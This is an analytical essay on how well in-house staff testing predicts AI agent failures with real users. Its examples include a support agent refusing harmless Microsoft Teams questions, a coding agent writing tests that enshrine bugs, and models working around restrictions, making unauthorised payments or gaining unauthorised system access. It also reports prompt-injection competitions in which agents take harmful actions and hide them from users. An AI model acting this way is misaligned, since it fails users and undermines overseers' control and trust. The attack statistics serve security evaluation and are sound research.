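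Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help. Its score on the rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. Agents often asked about the wrong things. In the main experiment, only 24% of their 609 questions concerned something the user had left out.

These users were all simulated, and in tau-bench the simulated customers tended to supply more details than people did. The share of losses due to omissions could therefore be higher with real users.

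### When people take a chatbot's medical advice

A large medical experiment shows how much of the correct information a model can provide may fail to reach the person who needs it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose a course of action, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites.

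When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these users on the course of action and better on the conditions.

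In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations. They failed to in the rest partly because users told them too little. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the opening message lacked information the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes of their own. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

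The larger loss came after the model had answered. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions on average, of which about a third were right, and participants were poor at picking the right one. Low effort may explain part of this loss. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, although one correct condition was enough to score and a longer list had a better chance of including it. Somebody who has been paid £2.25 and isn't ill may well write down one condition and move on. But a person who really has the headache might describe it worse because they are frightened.

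The data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. They were also chatbots, which could only give advice. An agent that books the appointment itself would avoid the losses that occur when users ignore good advice, but it would still depend on what the user told it. An in-house trial with medically informed staff would miss much of the problem, because the staff would know which symptoms to mention and which suggestion to take seriously.

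Better design can probably recover some of the loss. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health App. The trial compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that guides people through preparing for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated the conversations with the agents as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient's health, and about equally safe. More of the people who used the agents felt prepared. The trial didn't measure whether anyone reached the right diagnosis, so it can't show that newer systems have closed the gap Bean and colleagues found.

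### Failures that nobody reports

A tester who sees an agent fail will usually tell the team, but ordinary users often just leave. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Language models labelled failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, while 12% had plainly visible failures and the rest were mixed. Potts and Sudhof call the most common pattern the walkaway, in which the user abruptly stops.

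The 79% figure overstates how often users let a failure pass, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and had no chance to object. In conversations where the user sent more than one, the share of invisible failures was 50%, which is a better estimate. A follow-up in which newer models answered 2,000 of the old messages has the same problem. Failures were much rarer and most were still invisible, but every conversation consisted of a single message and a reply.

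A companion paper, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), comes closer to comparing informed testers with ordinary users. It used a language model to rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 conversations. The most skilled users ran into at least one failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled, partly because they attempted harder tasks. But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. About 38 in every 100 conversations therefore had a visible failure among the most skilled users, and about 3 in 100 among the least skilled. A developer who relied on complaints would see about 13 times as many problems from the skilled group, although its failures were less than three times as common.

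The comparison is somewhat circular, because the model counted refining a request and questioning the answer as signs of skill, and both make failures visible. It also provides no direct evidence about employees. Still, it gives a good reason to doubt that a fall in complaints after an agent moves from the office to the public means fewer failures, since the new users may be less likely to complain.

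Some users don't complain about a failure because they think the agent succeeded. In the tau-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that the software had scored as failures to be successes. Some of them were probably right, because the software accepts only one final state, even when there are other good ways to help the customer. Others must have believed the agent had made a change that it hadn't made or had made wrongly, an error that a real customer would discover later, such as when the wrong parcel arrived.

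### The help agent that wouldn't discuss Microsoft Teams

Salesforce, which sells business software, began offering customers an AI agent on its help site in autumn 2024. According to Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team*, the company started with 10% of logged-in users, which produced fewer than 150 conversations in the first week, and staff read them. After the agent recommended a competitor's product, the team told it not to discuss competitors and gave it a long list of their names. Customers then asked how to connect Salesforce to Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program that many of them use, and the agent refused to answer because Microsoft was on the list. The team replaced the ban with an instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest.

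The agent also misinterpreted the word "chat". When customers wanted help with their "live chat", a service they had bought, it treated their messages as requests to talk to a human.

The customers' reasons for asking seem to have mattered at least as much as their number. They wanted two programs to work together and did not care whether the agent obeyed its rules about competitors. Salesforce later wrote in a review that success depends on avoiding "nuanced mistakes that only emerge at scale". Scale does help with rare faults, but the company describes both faults as early problems, and it began with very few conversations.

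By July 2025 the agent had handled more than a million conversations, with a resolution rate of around 85%. Salesforce doesn't explain how it decides whether a conversation is resolved. If it counts everyone who leaves without asking for a human, the figure includes customers who gave up.

Salesforce hasn't published what its staff tried before the launch, so outsiders can't tell whether those employees could have caught the Teams problem. An employee checking the ban on competitors would naturally have asked the agent whether Microsoft's products were better, and counted a refusal as a pass.

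## Can colleagues' mischief stand in for real attackers?

Before releasing Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, Microsoft ran "extensive user studies with diverse user groups" and stress-tested the bot to make talking to it a positive experience, according to the company's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Within 24 hours of Tay's arrival on Twitter, a group of users coordinated an attack that made it post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

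When a colleague's prank works on an office agent, it exposes a weakness that an attacker could also use. Failed pranks are much weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because attackers who would profit from breaking it may know better methods and will keep trying for longer.

### What a playful colleague lacks

The table compares three kinds of people who try to break agents.

| | Playful colleague | Prize competitor | Criminal |
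|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | A laugh | Prize money, ranking, curiosity | Money or data |
| Skill | Often knows language models well, seldom fraud | Mixed, with a few experts | Mixed; can copy or buy expertise |
| Time | Minutes or hours | Days or weeks | As long as it might pay |
| Number | Tens | Hundreds or thousands | Unknown, but one person can attack many agents |
| Adaptation | Tries another story when the last one fails | Sees each result at once and refines the attack | Often can't see the result, but can practise elsewhere |
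| Risk if caught | None | None | Loss of access, prosecution |

Office pranks rarely test whether an agent would hide a theft from its owner. An employee who talks the office shop out of a tungsten cube usually tells everyone, but a real thief would try to keep the theft secret. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a prize competition that did test for concealment. In most of its scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the requirements in about 53% of those, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 seldom took the action, and its reply met the requirements in only about 24% of the cases where it did.

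Colleagues also tend to use only one method of attack. In the office shops they mostly talked to the agent, whereas a criminal can plant instructions in something the agent will read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger competition on the same platform, which belongs to the security company Gray Swan AI. Direct attacks through conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks through outside content succeeded in 27.1%. The two kinds of attack had different mixes of targets, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap was even wider for forbidden actions alone, at 4.2% and 36.8%. An agent that has resisted months of teasing in a chat channel has therefore probably withstood the easier kind of attack.

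An attacker with time to keep trying can be likely to succeed even when each attempt rarely works. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without extra safeguards, only 0.56% of its attempts succeeded, yet it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A colleague who made one attempt of the same quality in each scenario could expect 40 × 0.0056 = 0.22 successes and would have at least a 77% chance of finding nothing wrong.

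The number of attackers matters less than it might seem. According to the system card, one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are. A colleague making mischief, by contrast, usually reaches only one shop.

Pranksters adapt, as the newsroom reporter did when she moved from a tall story to forged board minutes. But they work mostly by hand, against one agent, and stop when it is no longer fun. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against attackers who could adjust to them, and included a competition with a first prize of $8,000. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that such attackers can easily get past defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

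A fixed list of tricks also goes out of date. The organisers of the 2025 competition turned its best attacks into a benchmark, and most agents broke nearly all the rules it tested within 10 to 100 attempts. By August 2026 Anthropic had stopped using the benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Even new attacks can be almost useless against strong models if they were developed on weak ones. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a more vulnerable model, worked on Opus 4.5. A company may therefore learn very little about a new shop agent by replaying the pranks that fooled its old one.

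In some ways, colleagues are better placed than criminals to trick an agent. They know which model they face, often know its instructions, and can try a dozen stories in an afternoon without being locked out. Anthropic's system card says of its own tests that real attackers usually don't know the details of a deployment and risk detection each time they try again. A successful prank can therefore overstate the danger from outsiders if it depended on something only an employee would know.

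### Twenty researchers and six agents

Researchers who study AI failures should be better substitutes for attackers than other colleagues are. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty such researchers test six agents for two weeks (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat services, lasting memory and the controls of a computer. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The team invited everyone in the laboratory and "interested collaborators" to try to break the agents, so most of the testers were insiders.

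The team wrote up eleven case studies of failures. One agent disclosed its fictional owner's social security number, bank account and medical details. Another gave a person who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. The same agent promised to protect an outsider's secret and wiped its own email set-up, but the message it was trying to delete stayed on the mail provider's server. Its owner, who had to reinstall the email software by hand, responded, "You broke my toy", a much milder reaction than a company would have to losing its mail system.

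Shapira and colleagues also describe five attempts that the agents resisted, such as a request to help fake the sender of an email. They say they wanted to establish that critical vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate failure rates. The eleven cases are a selection, so dividing them by the number of testers or days would not give a meaningful rate. *ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark for similar agents, likewise describes the laboratory's study as open-ended exploration to find types of failure, and its own controlled tests as a way to measure how often failures happen.

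The team also went against OpenClaw's security recommendations, which say that its agents are not meant for several users at once and that owners should not give untrusted people direct access to a channel such as Discord, the chat service the laboratory used. In addition, the team gave the agents unrestricted use of their computers' command line. Some of the failures were therefore those of a personal assistant in a role its makers had warned against, and an agent's obedience to strangers would be much less dangerous if they couldn't reach it.

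This objection would be stronger if owners generally followed the advice. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites a press report that 63% of internet-connected OpenClaw installations lack authentication. That is a different lapse from letting strangers talk to an agent, and the laboratory avoided it by requiring an access token for its control interface. But if most owners skip something as basic as a login, many probably also let strangers talk to their agents. The study's lax conditions may therefore be fairly typical, though its results don't show how typical the testers were.

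### One browser agent, two sets of attacks

Anthropic's published figures on Claude in Chrome show how much the source of the attacks matters. This browser extension lets Claude read web pages, click links and fill in forms with the user's own logins. Staff used early versions for calendars, emails and expense reports before a pilot with 1,000 paying customers began in August 2025. Anthropic conceded in its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, that "internal testing can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse".

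The pilot's users were not meant to attack the agent. Anthropic asked for trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose systems were not safety-critical, and it recommended starting with trusted sites. But the pages and emails these users opened could come from anybody. An attack on a browser agent usually comes from whoever wrote the page, who has not agreed to take part in a trial and may not know about it. In this respect the pilot was more realistic than an office shop. However, a thousand careful people are not a very rewarding target, so few criminals may have bothered to write attacks for them.

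Anthropic ran its own tests to measure resistance to attacks. At the time of the pilot, attacks in 123 test cases succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. A year later, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attack in the original test had succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even without extra safeguards. In a newer test by professional red-teamers, 3.8% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded, again without extra safeguards.

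The figures of 0% and 3.8% both describe the same model in August 2026, so they do not show a change over time. Anthropic ran both tests in the scaffold of Claude Cowork, another of its agents, but the attacks and the web pages around them were different, and the number of attempts probably was too. In November 2025, what appears to be the original test gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment. The newer test allows 10 in each of 129 environments. If the original test still allowed 100, the professionals' attacks did better with fewer attempts.

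The model's training probably contributed to the difference. Anthropic adds attacks that succeed against a current model to a library and trains later models on it, so Opus 5 was probably already familiar with the original test's techniques. The company kept the newer test's environments out of training. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that a model can resist every attack in its developer's established test and still fall for attacks from skilled outsiders. But it can't show how much of the gap comes from the professionals' skill and how much from the novelty of their attacks.

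The results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, are more striking. The first row of the table comes from a post Anthropic published in November 2025, and the second from its August 2026 announcement.

| Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 | Without safeguards | With the safeguards of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Attacks from professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7% |

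The safeguards stopped more than 80% of the automated attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only about 5% of the professionals' attacks. The two tests are not perfectly comparable. Anthropic ran the first without the model's extended reasoning and the second with it, changed the system that judged success, and selected the professionals' attacks for quality. But the safeguards could be equally effective against both sets of attacks only if these differences explained nearly all of the gap, which seems unlikely. The November post acknowledged that human security researchers consistently do better than automated systems at finding creative attacks.

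Anthropic's later safeguards did much better. With them, none of the professionals' attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Claude Fable 5. But when Anthropic published Opus 5's system card, it was still setting up the bounty programme in which outsiders attack that model directly. People who can study the new safeguards and adjust to them may succeed more often than the existing attacks did.

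The risk was also much less even than the 3.8% average suggests. The system card gives a nearly identical figure, 3.70% of attempts, or about 48 successes in 1,290, and adds that they all came from 11 of the 129 scenarios. Across those 11 scenarios, more than 40% of attempts succeeded. A user whose daily work resembled one of them would face a far greater risk than the average, and a handful of colleagues trying whatever came to mind could easily miss all 11.

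### From crowdworkers to bounty hunters

Developers have increasingly looked for testers with experience breaking systems. The attackers in Anthropic's red-teaming of chatbots, which Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022, were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a test of filters that block harmful requests and answers, Anthropic invited 405 people. Most reported experience getting around language models' safeguards, and some searched for security flaws full time for bounties. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-5 involved more than 400 outside testers and over 5,000 hours of work. That averages about 12 hours each, which is longer than most employees would spend on mischief but not long for a determined attacker.

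Public hacking events show how much a task's difficulty affects which testers are useful. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day event in September 2025 with 11 challenges against AI systems. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took an active part. About 98% of those 217 completed the introductory challenge, but about 34% completed the last one, which had several layers of defence.

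Almost any participant would have been an adequate tester for the introductory challenge. For the last one, a company that picked three active participants at random would have had about a 29% chance (0.66³) of choosing nobody who could solve it. Ordinary office staff would presumably do worse than people who chose to take part in a hacking event, so an agent with layered defences could look secure when tested by a company's staff even though a third of keen amateurs could break it.

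### A few people make most of the attacks

The two large prize competitions give the best public figures on what happens when many people attack agents. The 2025 competition ran for about a month and covered 22 models, and the one Dziemian and colleagues describe ran for three weeks and covered 13.

| | Challenge of March and April 2025 | Competition reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
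| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The near-identical success rates are probably a coincidence, because the second competition used newer models and required most attacks to stay hidden from the user. The report on the earlier competition also gives a rate of 12.7%, but this is the share of user sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. Comparing it with the 3.2% from the later competition would greatly overstate the agents' improvement.

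Dziemian and colleagues found that the 50 most active participants, roughly a ninth of all participants, accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. That works out to an average of almost 4,800 attempts and about 150 successes per person, compared with about 79 attempts and two or three successes for each of the other 414. The reporter who sent the newsroom's agent more than 140 messages was exceptionally persistent for a shop customer, but would have ranked far below the top 50 in this study.

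Dziemian and colleagues suspect that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, but persistence may explain more of that influence than skill does. If the same 50 people led in both attempts and successes, their success rate per attempt was about the same as everyone else's, and they succeeded more often because they made about sixty times as many attempts. But they may have taken on harder models or scenarios, which would hide an advantage in skill.

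Some individual discoveries did matter a great deal. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios and found five. The largest contained 63 successful attacks, spanning 21 scenarios and nine models. Four of the five groups each came entirely from a single participant. An organisation that leaves out one unusually inventive person could therefore miss a weakness that affects half of its agent's tasks.

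An office trial usually has the opposite mix, with many people making a few attempts each. Seventy employees making 79 attempts each would produce about 5,500 attempts, only slightly more than one of the top 50 made alone. The seventy would probably have more varied ideas than one person, but they would be unlikely to refine a promising idea a thousand times, which is tedious work without a reward.

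The prize money in the competitions was also small, about $86 per participant in each if spread evenly. Most competitors must have taken part for the challenge, the ranking or a small chance of a larger prize. A criminal who could empty a company's account would have reason to invest much more. Prize rules also steer people's efforts. The competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, but a thief has no particular reason to keep an attack short.

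In other respects the competitors had an easier task than criminals. Dziemian and colleagues report that competitors could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked model providers to switch off additional filters. The researchers therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn of conversation. They did not test attacks that build up over several turns, so the bound does not cover an attacker who can correspond with an agent for weeks.

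### What amateurs find

Defenders of playful testing say it finds absurd failures that specialists overlook. There is good reason to expect this, because competition organisers have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. The 2025 challenge had 44 scenarios with detailed success criteria, covering things like leaks of private data and forbidden purchases. While having fun with their agent, Anthropic's staff came across two failures that no organiser is likely to have included: it nearly signed an illegal contract for onions, and it tried to hire a customer as a guard for less than the minimum wage.

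Shapira and colleagues chose open-ended testing to look for "unknown unknowns". It would be hard to anticipate an agent disabling its own email to keep a stranger's secret. Once somebody has seen such a failure, others can test for it systematically. *ClawSafety* did something like this, using the eleven case studies to guide the people who collected its test data.

Testers can also know things about harm that security experts don't. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people from groups that are often stereotyped tried to get harmful responses from a language model in sessions of about 45 minutes. They made 82 attempts, of which the researchers judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. The success rate of 63% can't be compared with the 3% in the prize competitions, because each attempt was a conversation, averaging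 nearly seven turns, and the targets were quite different. The study shows that a small group of people who know what to look for can find many harmful responses in under an hour, but the high success rate doesn't by itself show that specialists would have missed them.

Employees without attack experience can discover kinds of failure, but their testing can't rule out attacks. They may be the first to notice that an agent sells metal below cost, an error that a competent thief could then exploit. But they could also spend a year on jokes without trying the dull, repetitive attacks that a thief would prefer. What they find also depends on what amuses them. Anthropic's staff liked tungsten, for example, so they gave a lot of attention to how its agent priced heavy metals.

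### How many users are hostile?

Even with a perfect imitation of an attacker, we would still not know how often real attackers turn up. If an agent deals with *N* people, messages or web pages a day, a share *h* of them are hostile, and a hostile one succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of successful attacks a day is *N* × *h* × *p*. Competitions and red teams estimate *p*. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their results as the frequency of real attacks, which also depends on *h*.

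*h*, the share of pages that contain an attack, can matter more than any difference between models. In an invented example, a browser agent reads a million pages a day across all its users, and 3.8% of the attacks it encounters succeed. If one page in 100,000 contains an attack, the agent meets ten attacks a day, and one succeeds about every two and a half days. If one page in 1,000 does, 38 attacks succeed each day. Switching to a model four times as robust would help a lot but would not make up for a hundredfold error in *h*.

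An office trial can't show how often real attacks occur, because the rate of pranks depends on how amused or bored the staff are. Developers can see some real attacks once an agent is in use. Anthropic lists "real-world monitoring" as a source for its attack library, alongside red-teamers and automated attackers, but its announcement of the browser agent's general release doesn't give the share of pages that contained an attack.

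An estimate of *h* from a pilot could also be too low for later use. Attackers choose targets that are worth the trouble, so the share of hostile content could rise as an agent gains users or permission to handle money. A kiosk that sells snacks and an agent that pays a company's invoices could run on the same model and be equally easy to fool, but the invoice agent would attract far more people willing to spend a month trying.

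## What does in-house use reveal that outside testing misses?

An engineer who relies on an agent to write part of a product has to deal with its mistakes, because otherwise the software won't run or customers will complain. The colleagues who teased the office shop's agent could stop when they got bored. This kind of dogfooding avoids several weaknesses of playful testing. The employee has a real task and may work with the agent for months. Employees can often look at its logs too, and they know whom to tell when it behaves strangely. Few outside testers have all these advantages.

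### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its ChatGPT chatbot. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automated tests before the release generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like the update. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions, completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

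The testers were experienced model designers who spend a lot of time with each new model and know OpenAI's written standards for model behaviour well. They could compare the update with its predecessors, whereas a user who gets a warmer answer than usual has little reason to suspect a fault. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it trained the model on, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test based on their ratings counts it as an improvement.

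However, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Vague unease is hard to act on. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that weird models are common during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is off about one. In its account, OpenAI also doesn't say how many testers had doubts, or how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. The episode shows that expert staff can notice a fault that user ratings hide, but delaying every release that feels odd to somebody might delay a lot of good ones. Wider use also exposed the fault quickly, and by the Sunday after the release it was clear from OpenAI's monitoring, which included user feedback.

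### Faults that take hours to appear

Prolonged use matters most for agents that work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for such work, which the company released to staff for limited, monitored use. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Previous models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, a fault that even a skilled tester can't find in a short test.

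OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and reported that improving the model on these tests made it behave more safely in later use. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of actions that each look acceptable can lead to something the user would never have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the cases they missed to be minor. However, OpenAI does not say how many sessions or failures there were, so outsiders cannot work out how often the model went wrong.

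OpenAI presents the post as lessons from internal use, but one of its main examples came from an internal evaluation, not from people doing their jobs. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only in a chat channel, but the model published them on a public website.

### Which disclosed incidents came from everyday work?

Few of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2026 clearly came from everyday work. In September, OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). All six arose during training and evaluation and involved unreleased models, according to Kanchwala (*OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. Two that Forlini describes in detail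 also look like tests (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model made an unauthorised payment while people were testing it. In the other, a model got round a website's access controls during a research task that an automated grader was scoring.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to it. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

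Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) draws some of its cases from staff's everyday work. It groups the cases by what Claude did, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction on access to data. The groups don't separate staff use from evaluations, so they can't show which produces more trouble. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

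These incidents are therefore weak evidence about what employees notice while they work, but better evidence for the value of a developer's logs. Anthropic found its first three cases in about 141,000 transcripts, then came across a fourth in a set that its search had missed. It then ran a search that no outside tester could have run, scanning roughly 481 million transcripts and having Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found nothing else as severe.

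Having the logs doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them in time. In October, OpenAI added four cases from June to its page, three of which it hadn't noticed until August or September. In an evaluation, there may be nobody to complain when the agent misbehaves, because there is often no user whose work suffers. Employees who use agents for their own work can complain, but they also miss things. According to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's automated system for reviewing staff sessions with coding agents caught everything that staff had reported, as well as cases they might have missed.

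### Ten months in Microsoft's .NET code

Microsoft has published one of the most detailed records of in-house use. Its .NET team maintains a software platform with more than seven million monthly active developers. In May 2025 the team began using a coding agent from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, on the platform's core code. The agent submits pull requests, which are proposed changes that people review and then merge into the code or close. By 22 March 2026 it had submitted 878. Reviewers had merged 535 and closed 253, so they merged 67.9% of the requests they decided on.

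At first, the agent submitted code that it could not compile or test, because the team had not given it build instructions and a firewall kept it from downloading the components it needed. The team then changed the firewall settings and wrote the instructions. The counts in this table follow from the success rates that Microsoft gives.

| Period | Decided requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first set-up changes, May 2025 | About 21 | 38% |
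| After the changes, to October 2025 | About 175 | 62% |
| November 2025 to 22 March 2026 | About 592 | 71% |

Microsoft credits better preparation rather than better models. This explanation is convincing for the jump from 38% to 62%, despite the small sample of 21 requests, because an agent that can't run its own code will do worse. The later rise is harder to explain because the instructions and the models were both improving while the staff learned which tasks to assign.

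Benchmark designers usually give an agent a working environment, which would have hidden the firewall problem, but a new customer could easily run into it. The .NET team represented outsiders well in this respect because they began on the day of the public launch without preparing.

The team also found faults that matter mainly to people who will maintain the code for years. Test code made up 65.7% of the lines the agent added in merged requests, and some of its tests treated an existing bug as the correct behaviour. Such a test passes now but fails when somebody fixes the bug. LeadDev, a publication for software engineering leaders, describes a related failure in which the agent patched one symptom of a problem and then wrote tests for the patch. A customer who only checks that the tests pass would miss both problems.

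Reviewers caught much of this. The team later reversed 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%), compared with 0.8% of all other merged changes. The agent's rate reflects the work of the agent and the reviewers together, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would perform without such careful reviewers.

The 67.9% can't serve as the agent's general success rate either, because maintainers chose its tasks and success varied widely by type of task. Reviewers merged 84.7% of its pull requests to remove old code but only 54.5% of those meant to improve performance. The figure also counts 56 closed pull requests in which the agent changed nothing, typically because a developer had changed their mind or the problem no longer existed. Without these, the rate would be 73%. Microsoft employees succeeded with 87.1% of their own pull requests, but they tend to keep the complex work for themselves,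 so the 19-point gap doesn't measure how much worse the agent is.

### Skilled people on familiar ground

Only people with maintainer rights could start the agent in the .NET repository, and they often worked out part of the answer themselves. One engineer told the agent what he believed was causing an intermittent fault and roughly how to fix it. The agent confirmed his diagnosis and wrote the fix, which he reviewed in about ten minutes. Somebody who knew only that the program sometimes crashed could not have written that prompt, and Microsoft found that vague bug reports led to vague fixes.

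The engineers were also patient, and took one request through more than 20 rounds of changes before closing it. An ordinary customer would probably have given up much sooner or accepted a poor version. The .NET code has been public for years, so the underlying models may well have been trained on much of it, which is seldom true of a bank's private software.

Anthropic's staff have even closer ties to the agent they use. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, mainly through its coding agent, Claude Code. They estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code.

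The company acknowledges that its survey was not anonymous, and respondents were rating their employer's product, so they may have given higher figures out of courtesy. The count of merged pull requests doesn't depend on opinion, but people can raise it by making smaller changes or taking on less important work. Staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it. If that share applies to all of the 59% of their work that involves Claude, it is about 16% of everything they do. Some of this extra work was useful testing and documentation, but some was work that nobody had previously thought worth the time.

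Employees also learn which tasks not to give the agent. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude, and they tended to give it tasks whose results they could check easily. As a result, many of the tasks it would have failed never appear in the logs. Anthropic suggests that these choices may explain why its staff report larger gains than those found by METR, a non-profit that studies AI. In METR's study, experienced developers working on code they knew well overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but METR's result is also a reason to distrust the 50% gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Newcomers would not have the habit of choosing tasks well, and many would lack the skill to spot a bad answer, such as the proposal from Claude that one of Anthropic's security engineers called "really smart in the dangerous way".

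Anthropic says that the findings likely don't generalise to other organisations, and they are also old now. Fast Company Middle East's *Anthropic’s office is surprisingly AI-first, even for an AI company* describes employees who rely on Claude and related products for most of their daily work.

### Inside and outside figures

The best way to see how much these advantages distort results would be to compare the same measure inside and outside a company. Few such comparisons exist, and in those that do, the two settings differ in more than who the users are.

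| Inside | Outside | Main obstacle to comparing them |
|---|---|---|
| 97.7% of staff sessions with Salesforce's HR agent ended without a support ticket | Salesforce's customer help agent resolved around 85% of conversations | Different questions and possibly different definitions of success |
| 87.1% of pull requests by Microsoft staff succeeded in the .NET repository | 79.7% of those by outside contributors succeeded | These are mostly people's own requests, so they don't compare users of the agent |
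| 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from Anthropic staff, February and August 2025 | About 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, October 2025 to April 2026 | Different periods, and probably different models |

Salesforce's inside figure is almost 13 percentage points higher than its outside one, but this is weaker evidence of an insider advantage than it seems, because most of the inside conversations would probably never have led to a ticket anyway. Salesforce's *1 Year, 70,000 Users* reports more than 300,000 staff conversations in a year, of which about 293,000 would have ended without a ticket at the inside rate. Over the same period, basic support cases fell by 20%, or between 21,000 and 26,000 cases, depending on whether the company's figure of 103,000 is from before or after the fall. The 70,000 users also averaged only about four conversations each, so in-house use doesn't always mean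 long contact.

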